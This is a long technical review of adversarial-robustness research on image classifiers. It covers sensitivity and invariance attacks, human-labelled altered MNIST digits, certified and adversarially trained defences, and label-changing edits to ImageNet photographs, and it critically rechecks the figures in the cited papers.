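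The best classifier measures a point's distance from the centre and answers "outer" if it exceeds 1.15. Jacobsen and colleagues study a slightly worse one, which ignores the last ten coordinates:

$$D(x) = \text{outer if } \|(x_1, \dots, x_{490})\|_2 > b, \quad \text{inner otherwise.}$$

They set b halfway between the largest value of this norm among inner training points and the smallest among outer ones. This model correctly classifies nearly 100% of a finite test set.

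Both attacks end exactly on the outer sphere, so the true label of the result is always known. The paper plots accuracy against the size of the attack but doesn't give the distances for a typical point, which can be worked out with simple arithmetic. A typical point has 490/500, or 98%, of its squared length in the coordinates the model sees. Below, the "seen length" is the length of that part, and the "unseen length" is the length of the other ten coordinates.

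For an inner point, the seen length is √0.98 = 0.990 and the unseen length is √0.02 = 0.141. The invariance attack leaves the first 490 coordinates alone and stretches the last ten until the total length is 1.3. The unseen length must then be

$$\sqrt{1.3^2 - 0.98} = 0.843,$$

so the point has moved 0.843 − 0.141 = 0.70. It is now on the outer sphere, but the model still answers "inner" because nothing it can see has changed.

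For an outer point, the seen length is 1.3 × 0.990 = 1.287 and the unseen length is 0.184. The sensitivity attack shrinks the seen part to just below b, then stretches the unseen part to return the point to its sphere. Taking b as the midpoint of the typical seen lengths, 0.990 and 1.287, gives 1.138. The unseen length becomes √(1.69 − 1.138²) = 0.628, and the distance moved is

$$\sqrt{(1.287 - 1.138)^2 + (0.628 - 0.184)^2} = 0.47.$$

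A real training set would give a slightly different b, but the result isn't very sensitive to b. With b = 1.13, the distance is 0.48.

| Point | Seen length | Unseen length | Total length | Model's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner point before attack | 0.990 | 0.141 | 1.0 | Inner | Inner |
| The same point after the invariance attack | 0.990 | 0.843 | 1.3 | Inner | Outer |
| Outer point before attack | 1.287 | 0.184 | 1.3 | Outer | Outer |
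| The same point after the sensitivity attack | Just under 1.138 | 0.628 | 1.3 | Inner | Outer |

Both distances are larger than the 0.3 gap between the spheres. The shortest way to move an inner point to the outer sphere is to multiply every coordinate by 1.3. This raises the seen length to 1.287, so the model correctly changes its answer. The invariance attack moves the point farther by changing coordinates that the model ignores. It can also change the seen coordinates, since the prediction stays the same as long as the seen length is below b. Doing so shortens the move from 0.70 to about 0.51, which is still well over 0.3.

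An ordinary robustness test would not detect this model's defect. At a typical point on either sphere, the smallest change that alters the model's prediction has size about 0.15, the same as for the best classifier. The changed point lies between the spheres, where the task assigns no label. At typical points, both models would therefore pass a test at radius 0.14 and fail one at 0.3.

Random testing would miss it too. The model errs on an outer point only if the ten unseen coordinates account for more than about 23% of the point's squared length. They typically account for 2%, and the standard formula for random points on a sphere puts the probability of their exceeding 23% at about 2 in 10²³.

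Jacobsen and colleagues say that the two attacks uncover different failures and that a full account needs both. In this example, the attacks do differ in the starting points from which they find errors. A sensitivity attack that stays on the inner sphere finds none, because the seen length of an inner point can't exceed 1 and so never reaches b. If a test set contained mostly inner points, a researcher who ran only sensitivity attacks could miss the problem. But every error that either attack finds is an outer point that the model classifies as inner, so the example is stronger evidence for running both attacks than for two separate defects.

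### Do trained networks make such errors?

The researchers added the ten ignored coordinates themselves. Gilmer and colleagues trained ordinary networks on all 500 coordinates and still found sensitivity failures. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. They attacked it by moving points in small steps that raised its loss, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that its true label couldn't change. The average distance from an inner point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random inner points were 1.25 apart.

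A simpler network in the same study shows what goes wrong. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which in suitably rotated coordinates z has the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1.$$

The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Any coefficient above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and any below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere. After training on a million points, the network had more than half of its 500 coefficients outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. For a typical input, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker can choose an input that lies along the directions with out-of-range coefficients, so that they don't cancel.

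The model that ignores ten coordinates is a special case of this network. Its coefficients are 1/1.138² = 0.77 for the coordinates it uses, which is within the range, and 0 for the ones it ignores, which is below it. All its errors are therefore again on the outer sphere.

With unlimited training data, the simpler network found a perfect solution. With a limited amount, Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be close by. If a model errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from an inner point to the nearest error is at most roughly

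$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{500}},$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4 = 0.10, and one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance to the nearest one. This holds however the errors are arranged, because in high dimensions even a small share of a sphere comes close to most of it.

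### A feature that survives too much

The spheres show an invariance failure in a model that lacks information. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to explain how training could produce such a failure when the information is available. They constructed a task with two classes and d + 2 input numbers. A fair coin sets a hidden value z to −1 or 1, and the inputs follow from it:

- x₁ is z/2, so it is always −0.5 or 0.5.
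- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Each of x₃ to x_{d+2} is a random number from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle is O(x) = sign(x₁). The constant k controls how informative the other inputs are about z. At k = 100, x₂ equals z only 50.5% of the time, so x₂ is almost useless for predicting z.

However, researchers usually discard odd inputs and standardise the rest before training, which reduces the variation in features unrelated to the label. Tramèr and colleagues model this cleaning by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, k is 1.1 and x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%. The cleaning makes x₂ a good predictor without changing x₁ or the oracle.

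They suggest a counterpart in MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, but it is presumably a poor predictor for handwritten digits in general, because people write at different sizes and with different pens. The count also stays nearly the same under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, since most pixels are near 0 or 1 and a change of 0.4 doesn't move them past one half.

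Suppose a classifier returns sign(x₂). Because x₂ is always −1 or 1, no ℓ∞ change of 0.99 can alter its prediction. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero, so a change just above 0.5 flips the oracle's label. An attacker who moves x₁ across zero and leaves x₂ alone creates an invariance example from every input the classifier got right. If the classifier was already wrong, the attacker leaves the input unchanged. The classifier's agreement with the oracle under attack is therefore 0%, although its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy (Lemma 7 in the paper).

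The lemma puts that accuracy above 1 − α/2, which is 95% here, but its proof leaves out part of the set-up. The training labels are supposed to be wrong with a small probability δ. If δ is 1%, sign(x₂) matches the recorded label with probability

0.9545 × 0.99 + 0.0455 × 0.01 = 0.9455,

or about 94.5%, just under the stated bound. The bound holds only if δ is at most α²/2, which is 0.5% here. The slip is small and doesn't affect the point of the example.

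The task also has classifiers with the opposite failure. Each of the d weak inputs says little about z, but their sum says a good deal. Take d = 10,000 and a classifier that returns the sign of

$$4x_1 + \frac{x_3 + x_4 + \dots + x_{d+2}}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

When z = 1, the first term is 2 and the second averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.05. The total therefore averages about 3, and the classifier agrees with the oracle on 99.8% of the cleaned inputs. If an attacker lowers each of the 10,000 weak inputs by 0.03, the second term falls by 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, which flips the prediction about half the time. A change of 0.06 flips nearly all predictions, while the oracle's label stays the same. With a million weak inputs, changes one tenth as large would have the same effect.

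Tramèr and colleagues state this result, their Lemma 6, for the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the highest possible accuracy on the recorded labels. They say it agrees with the oracle with probability at least 1 − δ but is vulnerable to changes whose size shrinks like 1/√d. The lemma doesn't hold for the task as defined. Because the labelling mistakes are random, the other inputs add no information about the recorded label once x₁ is known. The classifier sign(x₁) is therefore Bayes-optimal, and it withstands any change below 0.5. The lemma needs a further assumption that makes the weak inputs useful for prediction. A footnote in the paper mentions one candidate, making x₁ hard for some kinds of classifier to learn.

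The table compares four classifiers, leaving out label noise. All of its figures follow from the definitions above.

| Classifier | Accuracy, k = 100 | Accuracy, k = 1.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.4, k = 1.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.99, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁), the oracle's rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The weighted sum | 62% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| sign(x₂) | 50.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
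| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The true label can change once the radius reaches 0.5. At a radius of 0.4, robust accuracy correctly ranks the oracle's rule first, but at 0.99 it ranks that rule last, below even the constant classifier. The first column shows that sign(x₂) also does badly without an attacker, but a researcher who trained and tested on cleaned data would never see that column.

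The example suggests a possible remedy of randomising x₂ and the weak inputs during training so that only x₁ predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on digits by rotating and shifting them. In the constructed task, the designer knows which inputs are irrelevant, whereas for pictures someone has to decide.

### Changes that leave the label exactly as it was

In the previous task, an attacker who stays below 0.5 can't alter the label. In the linear model of *The Fourth Quadrant*, changes at right angles to the one direction that matters leave the label unaltered at any size. If θ is that direction, and γ is the variance of the inputs along it, the true answer is

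$$y = \frac{\theta^\top x}{\sqrt{\gamma}}.$$

A change Δ preserves the label if θᵀΔ = 0. The other d directions do not affect the label, and the inputs have variance 1 along each of them.

The paper studies predictors built as weighted sums of the training inputs, which is what gradient methods produce when they start from zero in a linear model. The training inputs contain irrelevant components, so the predictor picks some of them up. Its weights have the form

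$$u = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\,\theta + v, \qquad \theta^\top v = 0.$$

Here r is the share of a true change along θ that appears in the prediction, and v is the unwanted remainder. The perfect predictor has r = 1 and v = 0. On random test inputs, the average squared error is (1 − r)² + ‖v‖². An attacker can cause a larger error by choosing an input change Δ in the direction of v. If the attacker may change each coordinate by δ on average, so that Δ has length δ√d, the output can change by at most δ√d‖v‖.

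With γ = 100, d = 50,000, 500 training inputs and δ = 0.1, these formulas give the figures below. The labels have a standard deviation of 1.

| Predictor | r | Squared error on random inputs | Largest output change with the label fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every training label exactly | 0.5 | 0.2525 | 1.1 |
| The same weights, doubled | 1 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| The perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

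*The Fourth Quadrant* defines only sensitivity, but r below 1 is a natural counterpart to an invariance failure. The first predictor registers only half of any true change along θ. Doubling its weights corrects this and cuts the ordinary error from 0.25 to 0.01, but also doubles the sensitivity. For a fixed amount of training data, even the best weighted sum has a sensitivity proportional to r. This trade-off comes from limited data rather than the task itself, since the perfect predictor has neither problem. With 50,000 training inputs, the lowest sensitivity at r = 1 falls from 2.2 to 0.22.

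Setting r = 1 doesn't remove invariance failures altogether, because the remainder v can cancel the effect of a real change on the prediction. For the second predictor, ‖v‖ is 0.1. If an input moves by 10 along θ and by 10 in the direction opposite to v, the true answer rises by 10/√100 = 1. The prediction gains 1 from the first move and loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 from the second, so it doesn't change. The input changes by only about 0.06 per coordinate. The sensitivity and invariance failures here both come from the unwanted weights in v, so removing v would fix both.

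### From constructed tasks to real data

These tasks prove that a model can be almost perfect on random inputs and still have both kinds of failure, and that a feature can be predictive and very robust without determining the true label. They can't establish how often either happens in real data, because the designer chose which features exist. The ten unseen coordinates, x₂ and the cleaning step are all assumptions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a constructed task with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. The task deliberately leaves out non-robust features to concentrate on the relation between robust ones. That is sensible for the paper's question, but it means the task can't reveal a failure caused by non-robust features.

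The distances are also specific to each design. The values 0.70 and 0.47 depend on the arbitrary radius of 1.3 and on hiding ten coordinates from the model. If the model ignored only one coordinate, a typical inner point would have to move about 0.79 to reach the outer sphere while the coordinates the model sees stay fixed. The bound on the distance to the nearest error relies on the geometry of a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues leave open whether similar conclusions hold for other datasets.

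The overly robust feature is the best-supported description of real data, because researchers can test for it. One network is provably 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, so something in those digits predicts the label and survives changes of that size. To measure how often such changes alter what people see, researchers have to alter digits within that radius and ask people to read them.

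## Attacks on handwritten digits checked by human labellers

The simplest digit classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues discussed in March 2019 has an invariance failure simple enough to work out by hand. The classifier sets every pixel above 0.5 to full ink and every other pixel to blank before passing the picture to a neural network. This barely reduces accuracy, because nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier very robust in ℓ∞ distance. If an attacker raises a blank pixel by 0.4 or lowers a fully inked one by 0.4, the network receives the same input as before.

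An attacker can exploit the threshold by starting with a 1, fading its stroke to 0.51 and drawing the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.49. No pixel changes by more than 0.49. People see an evenly grey 4, but the threshold restores the old stroke and deletes the new ones, so the network receives the original 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images like this. Retraining the network wouldn't help, because thresholding removes the difference between the two images before the network receives them.

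*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that networks adversarially trained on MNIST learn thresholding filters even when no threshold is built in. In its experiments, networks with explicit thresholds needed significantly fewer training images to become robust on new digits. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the leading ℓ∞-robust model of the time performed not much better than simple thresholding.

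### How the attack makes a new digit

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that never consults a classifier, so one set of human labels can test every model. Starting from a test digit such as an 8, the ℓ0 version of the attack has five steps:

1. Take all the training digits with other labels, after discarding the 20% that are least typical.
2. Rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the transformed digit that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
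3. Find the pixels where the two digits differ by more than 0.5, and sort these into regions with a clustering algorithm.
4. Copy every possible combination of regions from the 3 into the 8. Three regions give eight combinations.
5. Use a generative network's likelihood scores for each digit to choose among the results.

In the published example, only one of the three regions is needed to turn the 8 into a 3. Adding a second region also gives a 3, but puts extra ink at the bottom. Discarding unnecessary regions halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from the originals in 25.9 pixels on average, or 3.3% of the picture.

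The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It picks a target class that resembles the original (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4), finds a well-aligned training digit of that class, and moves every pixel towards it by at most ε. New strokes on a blank background can therefore be no darker than ε, while unwanted strokes can fade only to 1 − ε. At ε = 0.3, new ink reaches 0.3 and unwanted ink stays at 0.7. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap is half as large. It would close at 0.5, which is why the thresholding classifier is so easy to exploit.

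One of the researchers also edited random test digits by hand, using a pixel editor that enforced the limit. A person can hide an unwanted stroke by darkening the background around it, which the automated attack doesn't do because it moves every pixel towards a clean digit.

### What people called the altered digits

Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered sets. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so they were reliable on unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators gave the altered image the same new label.

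| Images | Number | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 100 | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 100 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 100 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% |

These rates are lower bounds on how often the ball contains a label change, because a better editor might change the labels of digits that this one could not. For at least 88% of the digits edited by hand at 0.4, ε*(x) is at most 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one radius for the whole dataset.

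The hand-made images also limit the robust accuracy of a classifier that always agrees with people. Such a classifier would change its answer for 26% of the hand-edited digits at radius 0.3 and 88% at radius 0.4. Robust accuracy counts each of these correct changes as an error, so it would be at most 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Each set has only 50 digits, so the limit at 0.3 could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84% for MNIST as a whole. Published classifiers have robust accuracy above 84% at that radius.

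Only some of the 40 people judged each image. Each person labelled 50 altered digits, which gives 2,000 answers in total. If the same people judged all five altered sets in the table, which contain 400 images in total, each image received about five answers. In that case, at least four of the five had to agree on a new digit. An image that 60% of the population would read as the new digit would pass this test about a third of the time, so the labels of borderline images depend partly on who saw them.

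### Counts that do not add up

For the ℓ0 attack, the 2020 text reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 although there were only 100 images. The 2019 text gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but its table gives a success rate of 55%. The 2019 text and table also differ for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. The text reports that people agreed on a new label for 14 images and on the original for 74, while the table gives a success rate of 21%.

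Both versions probably mix two ways of counting. When the researchers tested classifiers, they counted an image as a success if its most common human label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose that label. The 2019 counts leave 18 undecided images for ℓ0 and 12 for ℓ∞. If a new digit was the most common answer for seven images in each group, the totals would be 48 + 7 = 55 for ℓ0 and 14 + 7 = 21 for ℓ∞. Neither paper gives this explanation, but it would resolve both discrepancies. If it is correct, the success rates under the 70% rule were 48% for ℓ0 and 14% for ℓ∞ at 0.3.

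The lower rates would still show that people relabel some digits within the usual radii. The lower rates matter more for the tests of classifiers, because the labellers would then have disagreed about some of the answers counted as correct.

### Whether classifiers follow the new labels

Tramèr and colleagues gave the successful images to an undefended network and five defended ones. ℓ0 Sparse is a defence based on a mathematical transform of the picture. ABS, by Schott and colleagues, learns a separate generative model of each digit and classifies an input by which model best explains it. Binary-ABS is a variant of ABS. The two PGD models were adversarially trained using projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search, one with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and the other with ℓ2 changes of up to 2.

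In the table, "robust" is the share of digits that keep their original label under a sensitivity attack. "Agrees" is the share of successful invariance images on which the model gives the new human label. The ℓ0 sensitivity attack could change 25 pixels.

| Model | ℓ0: robust | ℓ0: agrees | 0.3: robust | 0.3: agrees | 0.4: robust | 0.4: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
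| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

The undefended network agrees with people most often on all three sets. At radius 0.3, the two most robust models, Binary-ABS and ℓ∞ PGD, never give the new human label. A classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most about 74%. ℓ∞ PGD has a robust accuracy of 92%, so some of its measured robustness must come from invariance failures.

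Tramèr and colleagues conclude that disagreement with people rises with robustness. The extremes in the table support this, but the models in between don't follow the pattern closely. Binary-ABS is the most robust model against ℓ0 attacks, yet it agrees with people more often than ℓ0 Sparse or ℓ2 PGD. ℓ2 PGD has almost no robustness at 0.3 but agrees with people on only 5% of the images. A classifier can be fooled by a sensitivity attack and still keep its original label under the invariance attack, because the sensitivity attack searches for the worst change for that particular model, while the invariance attack makes one change chosen without reference to the model. Some of the comparisons also involve changes that a defence was never claimed to resist, such as ℓ∞ changes for ℓ0 Sparse, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating these as successful attacks on the defence.

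Most models do better at 0.4 than at 0.3, although the images have changed more. One would expect this if people give both versions of an image the new label, since the larger change is more likely to change the model's answer too.

The samples are small. The percentages at 0.3 match fractions of 21 images, so the undefended network's 33% is seven correct answers and ℓ2 PGD's 5% is one. The undefended network beat ℓ∞ PGD on seven images and lost on none. If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all seven about one time in 64. This comparison is fairly convincing, but the difference between 14% and 19% is only one image.

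The choice of undefended network affects agreement with human labels as much as the defences do. The undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and 0% of the ℓ∞ images in the 2019 version, and on 80% and 33% in the 2020 version. The 2020 network is a ResNet-18, a standard architecture, while the 2019 paper calls its network only a "baseline". The ℓ0 results for all five defended models are identical in the two versions, so the researchers probably replaced the baseline and kept the ℓ0 images. That wouldn't explain why scores on the ℓ∞ images also rose from 0% to 14% for ABS and from 0% to 19% for ℓ0 Sparse.

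With the 2019 baseline, ABS and ℓ∞ PGD did slightly better than the undefended network on the ℓ0 images, and no defence did worse than that network on the ℓ∞ images. The finding that every defence increases invariance failures therefore depends on the 2020 baseline. Training several undefended networks and reporting the range of their results would make the comparison fairer.

The two versions also describe the models' mistakes differently. According to the 2019 paper, models that were wrong gave the original label, so every mistake was an invariance failure. The 2020 paper says only that they didn't give the new label. They may sometimes have given a third digit instead, which isn't an invariance failure.

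### A guarantee of the wrong answer

A certified defence provides a cleaner test because the model's behaviour inside the ball is proven. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduces CROWN-IBP. The method starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel in the ball and calculates the range that each number in the next layer could take. For example, if a lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.5, then 2a − b must lie between −0.1 and 1.1. Repeating this through the layers gives a range for the final scores. If the original class is certain to score highest, the model must give every image in the ball the same label.

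Ranges calculated this way become very loose in deep networks, which makes training unstable at first. CROWN-IBP adds a bound early in training that is tighter but slower to compute, and on most tasks gradually phases it out. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, this lowered the verified error (the share of test digits without a guarantee) from 8.21% to 7.02%.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the public CROWN-IBP model for radius 0.4, which is certified to keep the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within that radius. They tested it on every altered image in the 0.4 sets, including those that human labellers had not given a new label.

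| Images at 0.4 | Model gives the original label | Model agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | 96% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | Not reported | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives the certified model's agreement with people as 60% instead of 63%, without explanation. Either figure supports the same conclusion. People relabelled 37 of the 100 automated images, so a model that always kept its original answer would agree with them on the other 63. The certified model changed its answer on four images. To agree with people on exactly 63, it must have gained as many matches from those changes as it lost, so it matched them on at most two of the 37 relabelled images. If the agreement was 60%, it matched them on none of the 37.

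Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the proof remains correct. It guarantees that the model gives every image in the ball the original label, so the model must be wrong on any image there that people label differently. For a digit with a certificate, this follows without running the model. The important experimental finding is that a person with a pixel editor could change the human label of 88% of the digits while staying within the certified radius.

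The introduction describes 12% accuracy as "no better than chance", but the model nearly always gives the old label rather than guessing. Its score is low because the editor usually succeeded in changing the human label. The 12% is more useful as an upper limit on exact-in-the-ball accuracy for these 50 digits. A classifier that always agrees with people could also have a robust accuracy of at most 12% on them, so at radius 0.4 the standard measure would rank it far below the certified model.

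### Training at different radii

The six models in the earlier table differ in architecture, training method and purpose, so robustness is only one possible explanation for their different results. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained networks with the same architecture and varied only the radius of the changes they trained against. The ℓ∞ radii ran from 0 to 0.4. For ℓ0, which is hard to optimise, they trained against changes limited in ℓ1 (the sum of the pixel changes), with radii from 0 to 15.

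In both series, a larger training radius generally meant less agreement with people on the invariance images. The only exception was the ℓ∞ model trained at 0.4, which did slightly better than the other robust models, but the difference was not statistically significant. This design is better than comparing unrelated defences, but it uses the same few images, so differences between neighbouring radii could still be due to chance.

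Even networks trained to be robust at radii below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to miss the new label that humans gave the altered digit. The argument about ε*(x) doesn't fully explain this, because it applies only when the label changes within the training radius, and changes smaller than 0.1 rarely alter a digit for human readers. The networks must have learned to ignore larger changes than their training required.

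Ordinary robustness extends much less far beyond the training radius, as the accuracies on original labels show:

| ℓ∞ training radius | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | Accuracy under attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

A network trained for robustness at 0.2 has almost no robustness at 0.3, but it misses more of the label changes at 0.3 and 0.4 than an undefended network does. Both can happen because the sensitivity attack searches for the most damaging change, while an invariance image contains a faint new stroke that many kinds of filter could suppress. Training at a cautious radius may therefore still increase invariance failures outside that radius. The experiment doesn't identify which features the networks learned to ignore.

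### Rotating and shifting the training digits

Tramèr and colleagues' constructed task suggests randomising the irrelevant inputs as a remedy. To try this, they rotated and shifted each training digit in ten random ways, ran an ℓ∞ attack on every version and kept the most damaging result. At test time, they tried all the permitted rotations and shifts.

They expected this to make it hard to achieve robustness at a large radius. Their invariance attack finds a rotated or shifted 3 that lies close to an 8. If the training data include both that rotated 3 and the 8, a network that must keep its answer constant around each can be required to label the same image between them as both a 3 and an 8. Without the rotations, the two digits may be far enough apart for the network to satisfy both requirements.

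As expected, the networks became less robust to rotation, shifting and pixel changes applied together as the radius grew. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only when it began at a smaller radius. A developer could therefore treat a sharp fall in robust accuracy under this test as a sign that the radius is too large, without collecting new human labels.

Networks trained with the rotations and shifts also agreed with people more often on the altered digits than networks trained with pixel changes alone. But those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Rotating and shifting a digit removes only some of the cues that don't determine which digit it is. For example, the number of bright pixels, which Tramèr and colleagues suggest is an overly robust cue for an 8, barely changes when the digit moves.

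### Training on the altered digits themselves

Researchers can also train a network on invariance examples with their new labels. Rauter and colleagues generated 500 of these examples with the public attack code and asked ten people to label each one. They used the most common answer as the label, without applying the 70% rule. For comparison, they also trained on the labels the attack code assigns.

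Their network has the architecture that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST. The perturbation attacks have an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and the invariance test uses 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues edited by hand. In the table, "then" means the second kind of training followed the first.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Perturbation attacks | Hand-made invariance images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
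| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance examples with attack labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with attack labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then invariance examples with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

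Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hand-made images from 80% to about 58%. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' result using two newly trained networks with the same architecture, but it doesn't independently check the human labels, because it reuses their test images. The adversarially trained network did much better than the comparable ℓ∞ PGD model, which scored 0% and 16% on the automated images. But the automated test included only images that people had relabelled, whereas about 43 of the 100 hand-made images kept their original label, if they are the two ℓ∞ sets of 50. A network that never changed its answer would then score 43% on the hand-made images.

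After training on the labels from the attack code, the standard network classified only 7.9% of ordinary digits correctly, which is below chance. A modest number of wrong labels among 500 images would be unlikely to reduce accuracy this much, and the paper doesn't explain the result. The comparison still shows that people need to check the attack's output before anyone trains on it, as the success rates of 21% to 55% in the original study would suggest.

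Training with human labels avoided the collapse but did not improve on standard training. No method in the table beats the undefended network's 80% accuracy on invariance images. When the two kinds of training ran one after the other, the second reduced robustness to perturbations from 88.9% to 52.1%. Doing both at once kept robustness at 79% and recovered some of the accuracy on invariance images that adversarial training had lost.

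Rauter and colleagues compare the training methods at different values of ψ, the share of invariance examples among all attacks. Combined accuracy is ψ times the accuracy on invariance examples plus (1 − ψ) times the accuracy on perturbation examples. Training on both kinds together gives the highest combined accuracy when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.898. With equal numbers of each attack, it scores 75.0%, a small advantage over the 73.4% for adversarial training alone. The advantage grows to about 11 points when nearly 90% of attacks are invariance examples.

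Training was also unstable. After 923 iterations, the jointly trained network reached 87% accuracy on perturbation attacks and 76% on invariance images. Rauter and colleagues propose stopping early to keep such gains. To confirm that this works, they would need to choose the stopping point on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. They also acknowledge that they used one attack algorithm, one simple network, one dataset and only 500 altered images for training.

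No one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with newly altered digits and a larger panel. The same research group instead moved to more complex images. In *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 25 people as they classified partly covered images under time pressure. They used the recordings to decide where to cover an image or insert a patch from another one. Their results suggest that invariance examples are possible for complex datasets, but only with careful construction.

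## Photographs whose label changes within the permitted perturbation

A person could redraw most MNIST digits as other digits within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, but robustness tests on photographs allow far smaller changes. The standard ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (about 0.016) for ImageNet. A person probably could not paint a new object into a photograph by hand within these limits, though an algorithm that adjusts every pixel at once might do better. An ℓ2 limit also permits different edits than an ℓ∞ limit.

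### A pineapple and a layer of noise

Tramèr and colleagues edited two ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple (a change of ℓ2 size 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry (size 22). They also added random noise of the same ℓ2 size to each original photograph, which they describe as imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple and keep it for the noisy goldfinch, but an ℓ2 ball centred on the original contains either both pictures or neither.

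The sizes can match because ℓ2 takes no account of where in the picture the changes occur. ImageNet classifiers usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an object covers a share s of the picture, and replacing it changes its colour values by a typical amount c (the root mean square). The edit then has size

$$c\sqrt{s \times 150{,}528} \approx 388\,c\sqrt{s}.$$

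Changing an object that covers 1% of the picture, or about 22 by 22 pixels, by half the colour range gives an ℓ2 change of 388 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 19.4. The same change to an object that fills a tenth of the picture gives about 61. Noise of size 19 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by only 19/388 = 0.05, or about 12 of the 255 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such pairs will arise in any collection with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to hide the object.

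The radius determines how small the object must be. A common ℓ2 radius for adversarial training on ImageNet is 3.0, which allows a change of half the colour range in at most 12 pixels. The standard ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows that change in a single colour value of one pixel. The pineapple shows that ℓ2 distance doesn't measure meaning, but it lies well outside the balls that people test. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 excludes nearly all replacements of this kind, since some pixel almost always has to change by more.

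### Label changes at larger ℓ∞ radii

Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can still lay a faint pattern over the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2018 work by Co and colleagues, in which a pattern of size 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect. "Shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, so the correct label has arguably changed, although a viewer could still reasonably answer "cat".

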